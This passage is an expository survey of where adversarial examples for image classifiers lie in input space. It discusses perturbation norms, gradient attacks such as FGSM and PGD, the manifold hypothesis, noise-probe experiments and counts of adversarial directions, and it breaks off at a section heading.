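# Where adversarial examples lie in input space: their distribution around the data manifold

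## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and the sets whose shape is in question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term after finding such a picture close to every image they tried. Much of the research since then has dealt with building adversarial examples and defending against them. Fewer studies are about where they lie in the very large space in which every possible picture is a point. The misclassified points might form tiny regions scattered among the correctly classified ones, or they might form large connected regions. They might also lie along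 the surface that natural pictures occupy, or well away from it.

### Input space, budgets and attacks

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 axes. Input space is the set of all such points, nearly all of which look like static. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension. A classifier divides input space into class regions (some authors write "decision regions"), each containing all the inputs that it gives a particular label. The decision boundary is the surface where class regions meet.

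The budget, written ε, is the largest change to a clean input that still counts as slight. A clean input is an unaltered example from the dataset, and a norm is the rule for measuring the change. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list the three usual norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. All points within the budget of a clean input form a ball around it, which is round under ℓ2 but a cube under ℓ∞. In 3,072 dimensions, the corner of a cube is about 55 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, so findings about the shape of one ball cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

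"Wrong" can also be defined in more than one way. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions: the classifier's label for the altered input differs from its label for the clean input, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the clean input. The three definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation budget, but they differ when a perturbation can change what the picture shows.

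An attack is an algorithm that searches the ball for a misclassified point. Most attacks use the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by ε in that direction:

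η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the network's parameters, x the clean input and y its label. The perturbation moves x to one corner of the ℓ∞ cube around it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 caused a simple linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of the test images and a deeper network to mislabel 89.4%.

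An iterated attack takes many small steps. The usual one is projected gradient descent, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which alternates a small step that raises the loss with a projection that returns the point to the ball if the step has left it. The step follows the sign of the gradient under ℓ∞ and the gradient scaled to a fixed length under ℓ2 (*Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, 2020). The search normally starts from a random point in the ball, whereas the older iterated method started from the clean input (*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). The 2017 paper reports that different random starts often reach solutions of comparable quality. This suggests that the attack is strong, but two end points with the same loss could still lie in separate pieces of the misclassified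 set.

### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data lies on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than input space. For example, a fairly short list of changes, such as turning the head or moving the light, accounts for much of the variety among photographs of faces. The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within it. A crumpled sheet of paper in a room has intrinsic dimension 2 and ambient dimension 3, so its codimension, the difference between them, is 1.

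For images, the codimension is probably very high. If CIFAR-10 photographs had 40 intrinsic dimensions (a figure chosen only for illustration), the surface would have 3,032 independent perpendicular directions at each point. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a separate manifold and identify high codimension as a main source of adversarial examples. A decision boundary can separate the class manifolds perfectly and still lie close to them, and each extra codimension adds another direction in which a perturbation might reach it.

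Nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural images, and the evidence for it is indirect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary. For 32-by-32 photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box filled roughly 10^−1067 of the volume of input space, and the volume per dimension shrank further at higher resolutions. They had to add flipped, rotated and similarly edited copies of their images to get a box with nonzero volume. The result supports the idea that image classes occupy a vanishingly small share of input space, but it doesn't establish their dimension, since a box that extends in all 3,072 input dimensions also has a tiny volume if its sides are short.

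An on-manifold adversarial example lies on the data manifold, so it is a plausible natural image that the classifier gets wrong. An off-manifold one lies away from it. Taken strictly, this distinction tells us little, because the manifold has no volume and nearly any change to a picture, including harmless camera noise, moves it off. A useful claim therefore has to include a distance from the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) gives such distances for vision-language models, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Clean embeddings lie within a distance α of a manifold, and adversarial ones lie at least a larger distance γ from it. But that manifold is in the space of embeddings. A picture can be very close to the manifold of natural images in input space even when its embedding is far from the embedding manifold, so results of this kind don't directly show where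 adversarial pictures lie in input space.

### Four sets that go by one name

In papers, "the space of adversarial examples" can mean any of four things, and a result about one may have little bearing on another.

The adversarial set of a clean input contains all the adversarial examples within that input's budget, which make up the misclassified part of the ball. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring robustness by the share of the ball that this set fills. They argue that the usual measure, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, conveys little about how common such examples are.

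The union of these sets over a whole dataset has a quite different topology. If the budget is less than half the distance between any two clean inputs, the balls do not touch, and the union has at least one separate piece for every vulnerable image, even if each adversarial set is connected. The number of pieces then mostly reflects the number of vulnerable images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a continuous version of this union. They place a ball around every point of the data manifold, sampled or not, which produces a tube with the full dimension of input space, and they define adversarial examples as the misclassified points of the tube. Pieces that look separate around individual images may join up within the tube through images missing from the dataset.

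A whole class region is larger still. The "frog" region contains photographs of frogs, adversarial examples made from trucks, and a lot of random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network, the network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies sets of this global kind, which have dimensions near 3,060 in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space. A class region can be connected even when its overlap with a small ball is not, just as a horseshoe is one piece but a ball placed across its two ends contains two separate pieces of it.

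The last set is the finite sample that an attack returns, which is the only one an experimenter observes directly. It has no volume, and each of its points is a separate piece, so any statement about thickness or holes is an inference. This includes results from persistent homology, a method that counts components, loops and cavities in a set of points at every distance scale. The attack also biases the sample. The fast gradient sign method returns corners of the cube, while the iterated attack that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran stops as soon as the label changes, so its points lie just past the decision boundary. The two attacks can therefore return very different samples from the same adversarial set.

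### Rational numbers or broad regions

The first conjecture about the shape of the adversarial set was an attempt to explain how errors could be next to every image and still almost never turn up. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the classifier give an image x + r a chosen wrong label while all pixel values stay in range. They approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine, which always found such a perturbation. Yet the same networks did well on test images, and random noise hardly affected them. For one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused 100% errors, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%.

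Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability but are dense, "much like the rational numbers". A set is dense if it comes arbitrarily close to every point. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, yet a number picked at random from an interval has probability zero of being a fraction. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that has to separate positive from negative numbers. It is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one, so it never errs on randomly drawn test numbers, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to each of them. They then asked why a trained network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered no mechanism and said that the issue needed more research.

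Goodfellow and colleagues took the opposite view a year later. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the input from x to x + η changes the score by w·η, where w is the list of weights. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the n contributions add up, and the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 3,072, that is about 3.1. If the signs are random and the weights are equal in size, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change is 55 times smaller, about 0.06.

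This explanation implies that adversarial examples should fill broad regions, because any perturbation works if its product with the gradient is large enough. As evidence, the paper follows a single MNIST image along the fast gradient sign direction, varying ε. The scores change linearly over long stretches, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range, "not in fine pockets". A line through one image is weak evidence for the shape of a set in 784 dimensions, though it does count against tiny pockets along that line. Serban and colleagues also cite early work by Gu and Rigazio, who found the pockets relatively large in volume and locally continuous.

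Tanay and Griffin also objected to the linear explanation. They pointed out that the score w·x grows with the number of pixels too, so the perturbation's share of it stays constant. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the ℓ2 perturbation size needed to get 99% of them misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31. This was roughly in line with the image width, so the perturbation per pixel stayed about the same. They also built two artificial classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because changing the label requires changing the picture into a recognisable member of the other class.

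The 2026 measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues complicate that objection. They trained networks on the same photographs at several resolutions and took the most robust network at each. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the squared change per pixel needed to fool the network on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 distance still grew, but only by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7, where the MNIST pattern would predict about 6. So resolution does matter for real photographs and deep networks, but whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks remains open. Neither the objection nor these measurements support comparing adversarial examples to the rational numbers. The disagreement is about why the boundary lies so near the data, and Tanay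 and Griffin's own explanation, a boundary tilted towards the data, also puts a broad region on the far side.

### Why the rational-numbers picture fails for ReLU networks

We can rule out the first conjecture, taken literally, without experiments for ReLU networks, a large family of networks whose units compute a weighted sum u of their inputs and output max(0, u). Each unit is therefore either on or off. When the on-off pattern of all the units is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function. The inputs that produce this pattern satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit, so they fill a convex polyhedron, a body with flat sides and no dents. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any depth. N units have at most 2^N patterns, so finitely many polyhedra cover all of input space, a condition that *Provable Robustness of ReLU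 networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) includes in its definition of a piecewise affine function. Within one polyhedron, the inputs that score highest for a given class satisfy a few more linear inequalities. Each class region is therefore a finite union of polyhedra, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) explains.

Now suppose the misclassified inputs, which make up finitely many polyhedra, were dense in some ball. The closure of a finite union is the union of the pieces with their faces added, so the polyhedra and their faces would have to cover the ball. Faces have no volume, so the misclassified inputs would fill the whole ball except for a set of volume zero, rather than a tiny fraction of it. The rational numbers can be dense and still have zero volume only because there are infinitely many of them.

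Many current networks contain smooth units and are not piecewise linear, but continuity supports many of the same conclusions. If the class scores are continuous and the correct class scores strictly highest at a clean input, it also scores highest throughout some small ball around that input, so the ball contains no adversarial examples. Likewise, if a wrong class scores strictly highest at an adversarial example, all inputs in some small ball around it get the same wrong label, so the adversarial example is not an isolated point.

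A weaker version of the conjecture remains possible. The number of polyhedra, though finite, can be astronomically large, and the 2013 observations require only that the misclassified set pass within ε of every clean input, which it can do without being dense. It is still an open question how thick the misclassified regions are and how they connect. Knowing that they are made of polyhedra does not settle how they connect. A linear classifier always has convex class regions, but those of a deep network may be dented or disconnected, as *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) notes. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) constructs a small ReLU network on the plane with a class region in two separate pieces. In one piece, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are all below 1, and in the other, x₂ exceeds both 4 and 2x₁ + 4.

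### A thick region that random sampling never finds

Thickness is easy to confuse with probability. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes in 3,072 dimensions, and a clean input lies at an ℓ2 distance of ε/2, half the budget, from the flat decision boundary. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the adversarial set is a spherical cap, the part of the ball of radius ε around the input that lies beyond the boundary. The cap is convex, since the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so it is in one piece and has no holes. It is also thick, with a depth of ε/2 at the middle, a flat base of radius 0.87ε, and room for a ball of radius ε/4.

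To bound its volume, measure lengths in units of ε, place the clean input at the origin, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. A point p of the cap satisfies |p| ≤ 1 and p·u ≥ 1/2. Its squared distance from the centre of the flat base, u/2, is

|p|² − p·u + 1/4 ≤ 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4

The cap therefore fits inside a ball of radius √0.75 ε. Volume in 3,072 dimensions scales with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the cap fills at most (1 − 0.25)^1536 of the original ball, or about 10^−192. No feasible number of random samples would hit it. A random perturbation from the ball typically moves the input only about 0.018ε towards or away from the boundary, but crossing it requires 0.5ε. A single ℓ2 gradient step of length ε moves along u and reaches the deepest point of the cap.

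A single flat boundary near the data would thus produce the low error rates under random noise that Szegedy and colleagues took as a sign of rare pockets. Webb and colleagues also found that violations are usually too rare for direct random sampling to be feasible. They instead used a chain of easier estimates, in which each stage keeps the samples closest to being misclassified and draws new samples around them. If each stage kept a tenth of its samples, estimating the size of the cap would take nearly two hundred stages.

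An adversarial set can be disconnected without being thinner. Suppose the example had a second flat boundary on the opposite side of the clean input, also at distance ε/2, and everything beyond either boundary had the same wrong label. The adversarial set would then be two caps with a slab of correctly classified points between them. Each cap would be as thick as before, and the two together would still be about as improbable. An iterated attack with random starts would land in one cap on some runs and in the other on the rest, and every run would count equally as a success.

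## Adding noise to adversarial images: are they isolated points?

Random samples around a clean image are almost never adversarial, but we can also sample around an adversarial image. If that image were an isolated point or lay in a tiny pocket, a little noise would remove the wrong label. Tabacof and Valle ran this test in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), while the rational-numbers conjecture was still in dispute. They thought the answer mattered in practice because isolated adversarial images would be much less worrying than large, compact regions of them.

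### The noise probe

Tabacof and Valle attacked three classifiers. Two classified MNIST digits: logistic regression, a linear model with an error rate of about 7.5%, and a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.8%. The third was OverFeat, a deep network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For MNIST, they used 125 digits, each with a random wrong label as its target. For ImageNet, they used only 25 photographs and pushed each towards five wrong labels such as "lemur" and "safe". The attack looked for the smallest distortion that produced the target label, so the adversarial images probably lie just past the decision boundary.

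They then added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. Its variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the pixel changes in the original distortion, or about 0.18 to 5.7 times in standard deviation. For each image and noise level, they drew 100 noisy copies and recorded whether the classifier returned the original label, the adversarial label or another. They did the same with the clean images.

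They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to remove the adversarial labels completely, especially on OverFeat. They concluded that many adversarial images inhabit "relatively dense regions" of pixel space. "Dense" here means well filled, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning for the rational numbers. Clean images kept their labels under noise much more reliably than adversarial images did. On MNIST, weak noise returned more adversarial digits to the correct label with logistic regression than with the convolutional network, but the strongest noise also left more of them adversarial with logistic regression.

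Individual images varied widely around these averages. On OverFeat, in nearly every case, either all 100 copies kept the label they started with or all of them lost it. Intermediate results were more common on MNIST.

In an adversarial distortion, a few pixels change far more than the rest, so the changes do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Tabacof and Valle therefore repeated the probe with noise drawn from the observed distribution of pixel changes, but only at the original strength. On OverFeat, this heavy-tailed noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise of the same variance, while on MNIST the two had similar effects. A flat boundary that depends on many pixels would not produce the OverFeat difference, because the sum of many small independent changes is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution.

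### What a surviving label shows

Noise moves an image, adversarial or clean, only slightly in any one direction. An OverFeat input has 221 × 221 × 3 = 146,523 numbers, so noise as long as the adversarial distortion typically shifts the image along a given direction by 1/√146,523 of that length, or 0.26%. Even the strongest noise in the experiment shifts it by only about 1.5% of the distortion's length.

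This means the probe can fail to detect that a region is thin. Suppose an adversarial image lies in the middle of a flat sheet of wrongly labelled points, with correctly labelled points on both sides, and the sheet is 7% as thick as the distortion is long. Under the strongest noise, about 98% of the noisy copies would still land inside the sheet. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels, the same calculation gives about 14%. So the greater stability on OverFeat might come from the number of pixels and not from larger adversarial regions. The probe does rule out isolated points and pockets that are small in most directions. But it measures local thickness in typical directions, and a region that is thick in nearly all of them can still be thin in the few that matter to an attacker.

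Some adversarial images lost their wrong label in every noisy copy. If one flat boundary separated the wrong class from everything else, at least half the copies would keep the wrong label at any noise level, because noise is as likely to push the image away from the boundary as toward it. These images must therefore lie in regions of the wrong class that end, or bend away, within the range of the noise.

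Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, found more direct signs of such bending. They measured an image's persistence, which is how large the standard deviation of added noise can grow before fewer than 70% of noisy copies keep the image's label. For photographs of goldfinches, clean images were about 13 times as persistent as adversarial ones on the network VGG16 and about three times as persistent on AlexNet. Along the straight line from one goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", persistence dropped right at the boundary. If the boundary were flat, points equally far from it on either side would be equally persistent, so the drop suggests that the goldfinch region curves around the adversarial image.

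The result does not hold for every classifier. On MNIST, the largest convolutional network that Bell and colleagues tested had an average persistence of 0.79 for clean images and 0.09 for adversarial ones, but the order reversed for single-layer networks. The most heavily regularised of these, whose weights were kept small during training, averaged 1.92 for clean images and 12.22 for adversarial ones. Attacks on it needed distortions nearly three times as large as those on the convolutional network, and Bell and colleagues suggest that such large distortions move the image to a more stable point than the original. The digits that stayed adversarial under strong noise in Tabacof and Valle's logistic regression fit this pattern.

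Noise probes cannot show how the regions connect. The classifier labels only the end point of each random jump, so a noisy copy that keeps the wrong label might have landed in a separate part of the class region. Most copies also exceed the perturbation budget. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the adversarial distortion, so when the two are equally long, a copy ends up about 1.4 times as far from the clean image as the adversarial image was. The probe therefore samples the class region but reveals little about the adversarial set within the budget. It also cannot locate adversarial images relative to the data manifold, because noise moves both clean and adversarial images away from it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods, including Tabacof and Valle's, examine the boundary's shape in only one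 or two dimensions at a time.

### From error rates under noise to the distance of the boundary

Clean images survive strong noise for the same geometric reason, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to predict how far away adversarial examples should be. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d from a clean image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The label changes when this part exceeds d. That happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

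d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy copies are errors, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. The number of input dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph (150,528 dimensions). For the photograph, the noise is 167 times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary, yet it causes an error only 1% of the time.

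Earlier work had linked robustness to adversarial perturbations with robustness to random noise for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the link to nonlinear ones in *Robustness of classifiers*. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights withstands random noise with a norm about √n times the distance to its boundary, where n is the input dimension, and found that such bounds accurately predict the behaviour of deep networks.

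Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The attack gives only an upper limit on the true distance, so the results show that the formula agrees with the nearest errors found, which may not be the nearest that exist.

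They also drew flat slices of input space through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with an attack. In the two slices they discuss in detail, both errors lay in one connected piece of the misclassified region, and its edge looked nearly straight. The formula was less exact for these single images. On CIFAR-10 it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. On ImageNet it predicted 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Another attack on the same ImageNet photograph, which could use any wrong class, found an error at 0.024, so one slice can miss much closer parts of the boundary. The two errors in each slice are still connected in the whole space, because a path within a slice is also a path in the whole space. In these cases the adversarial example belongs to a region that extends far enough for random noise to hit it, and it differs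 from the rest of that region only in being closer to the clean image.

A related result follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ (below one half) of an image's noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and Ford and colleagues found five networks already near it. But the limit applies to distances from noisy copies, so it does not guarantee an error near the clean image. For example, an adversarially trained MNIST network was more robust than an ordinary network to small adversarial changes but no more robust to noise.

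Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves much less within randomly chosen sets of directions than within sets chosen by an attack. The boundary is therefore close to flat in the directions of random noise, even if it is curved in those an attacker uses, which helps explain why treating the boundary as flat works as well as it does.

### Noise ten times as large as the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call the same contrast the paradox of apparent stability. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each test image that a gradient attack could make a network misclassify, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple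 of the attack's ℓ2 length. The last three columns below give the percentage of these images that the network misclassified under at least one random perturbation. The figures for the class pairs are medians.

| Data | Images an attack could fool | Noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
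| GTSRB pairs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise is drawn from an n-dimensional ball of radius δ, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as large as the attack, this bound is about one in ten million. Under this flat-boundary model, 2,000 draws per image should have changed the label of at most 0.02% of images, but about 40% changed.

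A likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance because it searched along a single direction. In one example, 83 of 2,000 perturbations changed the label of a picture of a cat. A flat boundary at about a third of the recorded distance would produce that many changes. Curved boundaries, or several boundaries at similar distances, could also do so, and we can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is correct.

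Sutton and colleagues trace the paradox to the margin, the gap between the data and the boundary. In their model, each class fills half of a ball of radius 1, and the two flat faces are parallel, with the boundary midway between them. When the dimension n is high, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of its flat face. If the faces touch, noise of fixed length can move a typical data point about as far as the boundary, so it changes a steady share of the labels however large n becomes. If there is a fixed gap between the faces, the distance that noise moves points towards the boundary shrinks as n grows but the gap does not, so the share falls exponentially. A margin therefore protects against noise but also prevents noise tests from revealing how close the boundary is.

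This casts doubt on training with random noise as a defence against attacks, though the results conflict somewhat. Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise moved the nearest errors further away, but less than adversarial training did. When Sutton and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, increasing the training noise from at most 0.1 to at most 1 per pixel value raised the average length of a successful attack from 0.69 to 1.25, but reduced test accuracy from 96.4% to 84.0%. Part of the apparent gain may be an artefact, because images near the boundary are the most likely to become misclassified even without an attack, and the attack statistics exclude such images.

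## Counting the directions that lead to an adversarial example

Testing a network with random noise samples only typical directions, so it can't show how many independent directions lead from a clean image to a wrong label. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to measure that number in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that all fool the same network, and concluded that the adversarial examples that also fool a second network form a space of about 25 dimensions.

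### How many perpendicular directions can share one gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss at a clean image, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. Consider k vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, that each have a dot product of at least α|g| with g. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the largest possible k is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller.

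The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared components of g along orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most |g|², so

|g|² ≥ (u₁·g)² + … + (u_k·g)² ≥ kα²|g|²

and therefore k ≤ 1/α². To reach the limit, rotate the vectors until g makes the same angle with all of them. Then g points along u₁ + … + u_k, a sum with length √k, and each vector has a component |g|/√k along g. This is at least α|g| whenever k ≤ 1/α². A cube balanced on one corner shows the case of three dimensions: the three edges that meet at that corner are perpendicular, yet each of them rises by 1/√3, or 58%, of its length.

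Now put a flat decision boundary at a distance d from the image and allow a budget ε in the ℓ2 norm. A step of length ε reaches the boundary if its component straight towards the boundary is at least d, so α = d/ε. The number of orthogonal adversarial directions is then

k = (ε/d)², rounded down

A budget equal to the distance gives one direction, twice the distance gives four, and five times the distance gives 25.

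Tramèr and colleagues state the condition in terms of the loss. If the loss must rise by γ to change the label, and the gradient predicts the rise correctly, then α = γ/(ε|g|). Their paper inverts this fraction, and the next sentence describes a count that grows with γ and shrinks with ε. This must be a slip, because a larger budget ε cannot remove directions. It does not affect the lemma or its proof.

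The formula shows that the count is not a dimension of the misclassified region. For CIFAR-10, the half-space beyond a flat boundary always has the full 3,072 dimensions, but its count can be 1, 4 or 25, depending on the attacker's budget. The spherical cap described earlier, with the boundary at half the budget, has a count of four. We would expect a count of 25 if the budget were five times the distance to the boundary, so that count gives no reason to think that the region is thin in the other directions.

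### Tramèr and colleagues' counts

Nobody knows in advance how far the loss must rise, so Tramèr and colleagues built an orthogonal set of vectors for each of several values of γ, tried every vector on the network, and kept the set with the most vectors that fooled it. On MNIST digits, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 5, they found an average of 44.28 directions per digit for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. An average of 24.87 of these directions transferred, meaning they also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred.

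A flat boundary would have to lie 0.75 from a digit to allow 44 directions at this budget. For a closely related network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the attack direction, which would allow only nine. Averaging probably explains part of the gap. The count is proportional to the inverse square of the distance, so a few digits very close to the boundary can raise the average count a lot.

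Clipping is another likely cause. After building the vectors, Tramèr and colleagues cut off pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which changes a vector's direction. Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of vectors was still exactly orthogonal after clipping. The lemma does not limit the number of non-orthogonal vectors, because they can all point close to the gradient's direction. The published counts may therefore be too high, though it is hard to tell by how much.

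Tramèr and colleagues also tested random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the vectors span. In the fully connected pair, 99% of them fooled the first network and 89% fooled the second. The figures for the convolutional pair were 80% and 63%. The paper does not specify how it sampled these perturbations, so the results don't establish that the whole span is adversarial. Suppose the boundary is flat and k takes its largest value. Any mixture of the vectors with positive weights, scaled to length ε, then crosses the boundary, so nearly 100% should succeed. If the weights can also be negative, half of the mixtures point away from the boundary, and only about 16% cross it. A rate of 99% is therefore unsurprising if the weights were all positive, but if they could have either sign, it would mean that the network misclassifies the digit when it is moved this far in nearly any direction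 within the span.

The same approach worked on malware. The DREBIN dataset describes Android programs by yes-or-no features, of which Tramèr and colleagues kept 1,000. They found at least one successful perturbation for 89% of the programs, changing at most 10 features per perturbation. Each program had on average 42 successful perturbations, no two of which changed the same feature, and 22 of them transferred.

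Directions transfer when two networks place their boundaries close together. In the attack direction, the boundaries of two ordinary MNIST networks were 0.32 apart on average, far less than the 1.64 between the digit and the first boundary. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, still too little to stop a perturbation of length 5 from transferring. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that if several linear classifiers separate the same two classes perfectly, the direction perpendicular to the widest-margin boundary leads to an error in all of them. Their definition puts no limit on the distance, so the theorem does not guarantee that the perturbation is small.

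Different models do not always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial pattern to two central pixels of MNIST digits that a quadratic classifier could use but a linear one could not. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for either one did not fool the other.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested attacks restricted to random directions rather than orthogonal directions that line up with the gradient. For each image, they drew a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, for example by choosing at random which m pixel values could change, and ran projected gradient descent with all changes to the image confined to it. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10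 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues also found a simple exchange rate between dimensions and budget. For an ℓp norm with p above 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity

ε (m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Under ℓ2, this is ε√(m/n), so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions does about as well as an unrestricted attacker with a tenth of the budget. Under ℓ∞ it is ε·m/n, so the same restriction is like dividing the budget by 100. The rule held only partly under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

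A linear classifier with weights w obeys the same rule. Under ℓ2, only the part of w inside the subspace contributes to the attack. A random subspace keeps m/n of the squared length of w on average, so the distance to the boundary within the subspace grows by a factor of √(n/m). Under ℓ∞, the largest change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and a random choice of m coordinates keeps m/n of that sum. *Robustness of classifiers* had already derived the square-root rule for ℓ2, for linear classifiers and for boundaries that do not curve too much.

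This result and the lemma describe the same geometry. Suppose we randomly divide the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 into 25 orthogonal subspaces of about 123 dimensions each. Each subspace contains about 1/25 of the gradient's squared norm, so the boundary is five times as far away within it as in the full space. A perturbation budget of five times the original distance therefore gives 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, one in each subspace. If we keep dividing until each subspace is a single line, the boundary is typically √n times as far away along each line, as it is for random noise.

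### Across many linear pieces

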